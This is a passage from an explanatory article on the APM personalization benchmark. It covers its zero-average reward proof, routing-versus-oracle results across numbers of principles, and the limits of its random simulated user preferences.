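2. The program draws C without regard to the user, the request or the response. The average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages, so E[Cⱼᵢ·aᵢ·gⱼ(y)] = E[Cⱼᵢ]·E[aᵢ·gⱼ(y)].
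3. Every entry of C is as likely to be positive as negative, so E[Cⱼᵢ] = 0.
4. Every term therefore averages zero, and so does their sum.

To see the cancellation, suppose there are two attributes, enthusiastic and verbose, and two principles, persuasive and casual. The user is enthusiastic and terse, so a₁ = 1 and a₂ = −1. C links enthusiasm to persuasiveness and verbosity to casualness, and a coin toss determines the sign of each link. The judge scores a generic response 8 for persuasiveness and 3 for casualness.

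For comparison, suppose another model has learned what the user wants. The judge gives that model's response 8 for each principle the user wants and 2 for each one the user wants to avoid.

| Link signs (enthusiastic, verbose) | What this user wants | Reward for the generic response | Reward for the tailored response |
|---|---|---|---|
| +, + | Persuasive, not casual | 8 − 3 = 5 | 8 − 2 = 6 |
| +, − | Persuasive and casual | 8 + 3 = 11 | 8 + 8 = 16 |
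| −, + | Neither | −8 − 3 = −11 | −2 − 2 = −4 |
| −, − | Casual, not persuasive | −8 + 3 = −5 | −2 + 8 = 6 |
| Average | | 0 | 6 |

If the judge scored persuasive writing too highly and gave the generic response a 10, the four rewards would be 7, 13, −13 and −7, which still average zero. The expected win rate between two generic responses is also exactly 50%, counting ties as half. This is because every matrix is as likely as the one with all its signs reversed, and if one response wins under the first, the other wins by the same margin under the second.

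The second step of the proof fails for the tailored response, because that response depends on C. A system can learn about C only from feedback. *APM* provides this feedback by letting the system query simulated training users for scores. Without it, a system that perfectly recognised every enthusiastic user would still average zero, because it could not tell from a user's messages what enthusiastic users want in that run.

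The guarantee covers the average over many matrices, and the researchers used ten. Any single matrix can favour a generic model by luck. The judge's bias is also removed only from the baseline, so if the judge is poor at recognising persuasive writing, the scores of personalised systems will still be wrong.

### When an inferred label beats the true one

The best method in *APM*'s main comparison was routing. A small classifier reads two of a user's past prompts and predicts which principle matters most to the user, and in which direction. The system then turns this prediction into an instruction, such as "be persuasive". The routing oracle uses the user's true top principle instead of a predicted one.

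*APM* reports a win/loss ratio, which is the number of users for whom the personalised response scored higher than the generic one, divided by the number for whom it scored lower. With Qwen3.5-27B and ten principles, the ratio was 1.79 for routing and 2.88 for the oracle, equivalent to winning 64% and 74% of comparisons, excluding ties. Systems that retrieved information about similar users reached at most 1.17. Training the routing classifier on the full set of scores raised its ratio to 1.90, and giving it four past prompts instead of two raised it to 2.21. Most of the gap between routing and the oracle therefore came from incomplete knowledge of the user.

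Even with the true label, the system lost about a quarter of the comparisons that were not ties. The researchers point out that many requests, such as short factual questions, leave little room for style, and that a generic response sometimes matches a user's taste by chance.

The oracle's advantage disappeared when the benchmark had fewer attributes and principles.

| Number of attributes and of principles | Routing: average gain in score | Oracle: average gain in score | Routing: win/loss | Oracle: win/loss |
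|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.47 | 2.43 | 4.61 | 5.22 |
| 4 | 2.32 | 2.29 | 3.78 | 3.23 |
| 6 | 1.91 | 2.12 | 2.58 | 2.85 |
| 8 | 1.39 | 2.04 | 2.18 | 2.89 |
| 10 | 1.11 | 1.93 | 1.79 | 2.88 |

With four principles, the inferred label beat the true one on both average gain and win/loss ratio. With two, it had a slightly higher average gain but a lower win/loss ratio. The researchers do not explain these results. The differences in average gain are only 0.03 and 0.04, so they could be noise.

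The design also allows an inferred label to work better than the true one. To train the classifier, the researchers wrote two responses for each principle, one following it and one avoiding it, and had the simulated user score both. The training label is the principle with the largest difference in score, which need not be the user's true top principle. Suppose a user wants responses that are not emotionally neutral. An instruction to avoid neutrality may have little effect on the writing, while an instruction to be casual may make it much livelier. The classifier would then learn to label this user "casual", which describes the user's preference incorrectly but earns a higher reward.

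Such an advantage could show when there are few principles, because the classifier has few wrong answers to choose from, but with ten principles, mistakes about the user would outweigh it. Whichever explanation is right, the oracle's score is again only a loose upper bound.

The reward also measures only style. Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell from 81.0% to 74.8% with the oracle's instruction and to 70.5% with routing. *APM* reports these losses separately, which is necessary because they do not affect the win/loss ratio.

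### The price of random preferences

The preferences in *APM* are random, unlike those of real people, so anxious users are as likely to dislike a gentle reply as to want one. Among real people, the way someone writes may be a fair clue to what they would like to read, but guesses based on it do not raise scores on average in *APM*. This protects the test from stereotypes, but it also excludes knowledge about people that could be useful.

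VIBE-Bench uses a fixed rule linking personality to coping strategies, which is plausible but often wrong about individuals. *APM* does not claim that any such rule is true, so it can test whether a system learns an arbitrary rule from feedback and applies it to someone new, but not whether the system understands people.

The users are also simpler than people. A language model rewrote ordinary prompts to display each attribute, sometimes heavy-handedly. The prompts of anxious users contain "nervous about" thousands of times as often as other prompts do. Each user's tastes stay the same for every request, so the benchmark includes no one like Maya, whose preferred length depends on what she is asking. The systems also know the list of possible principles in advance.
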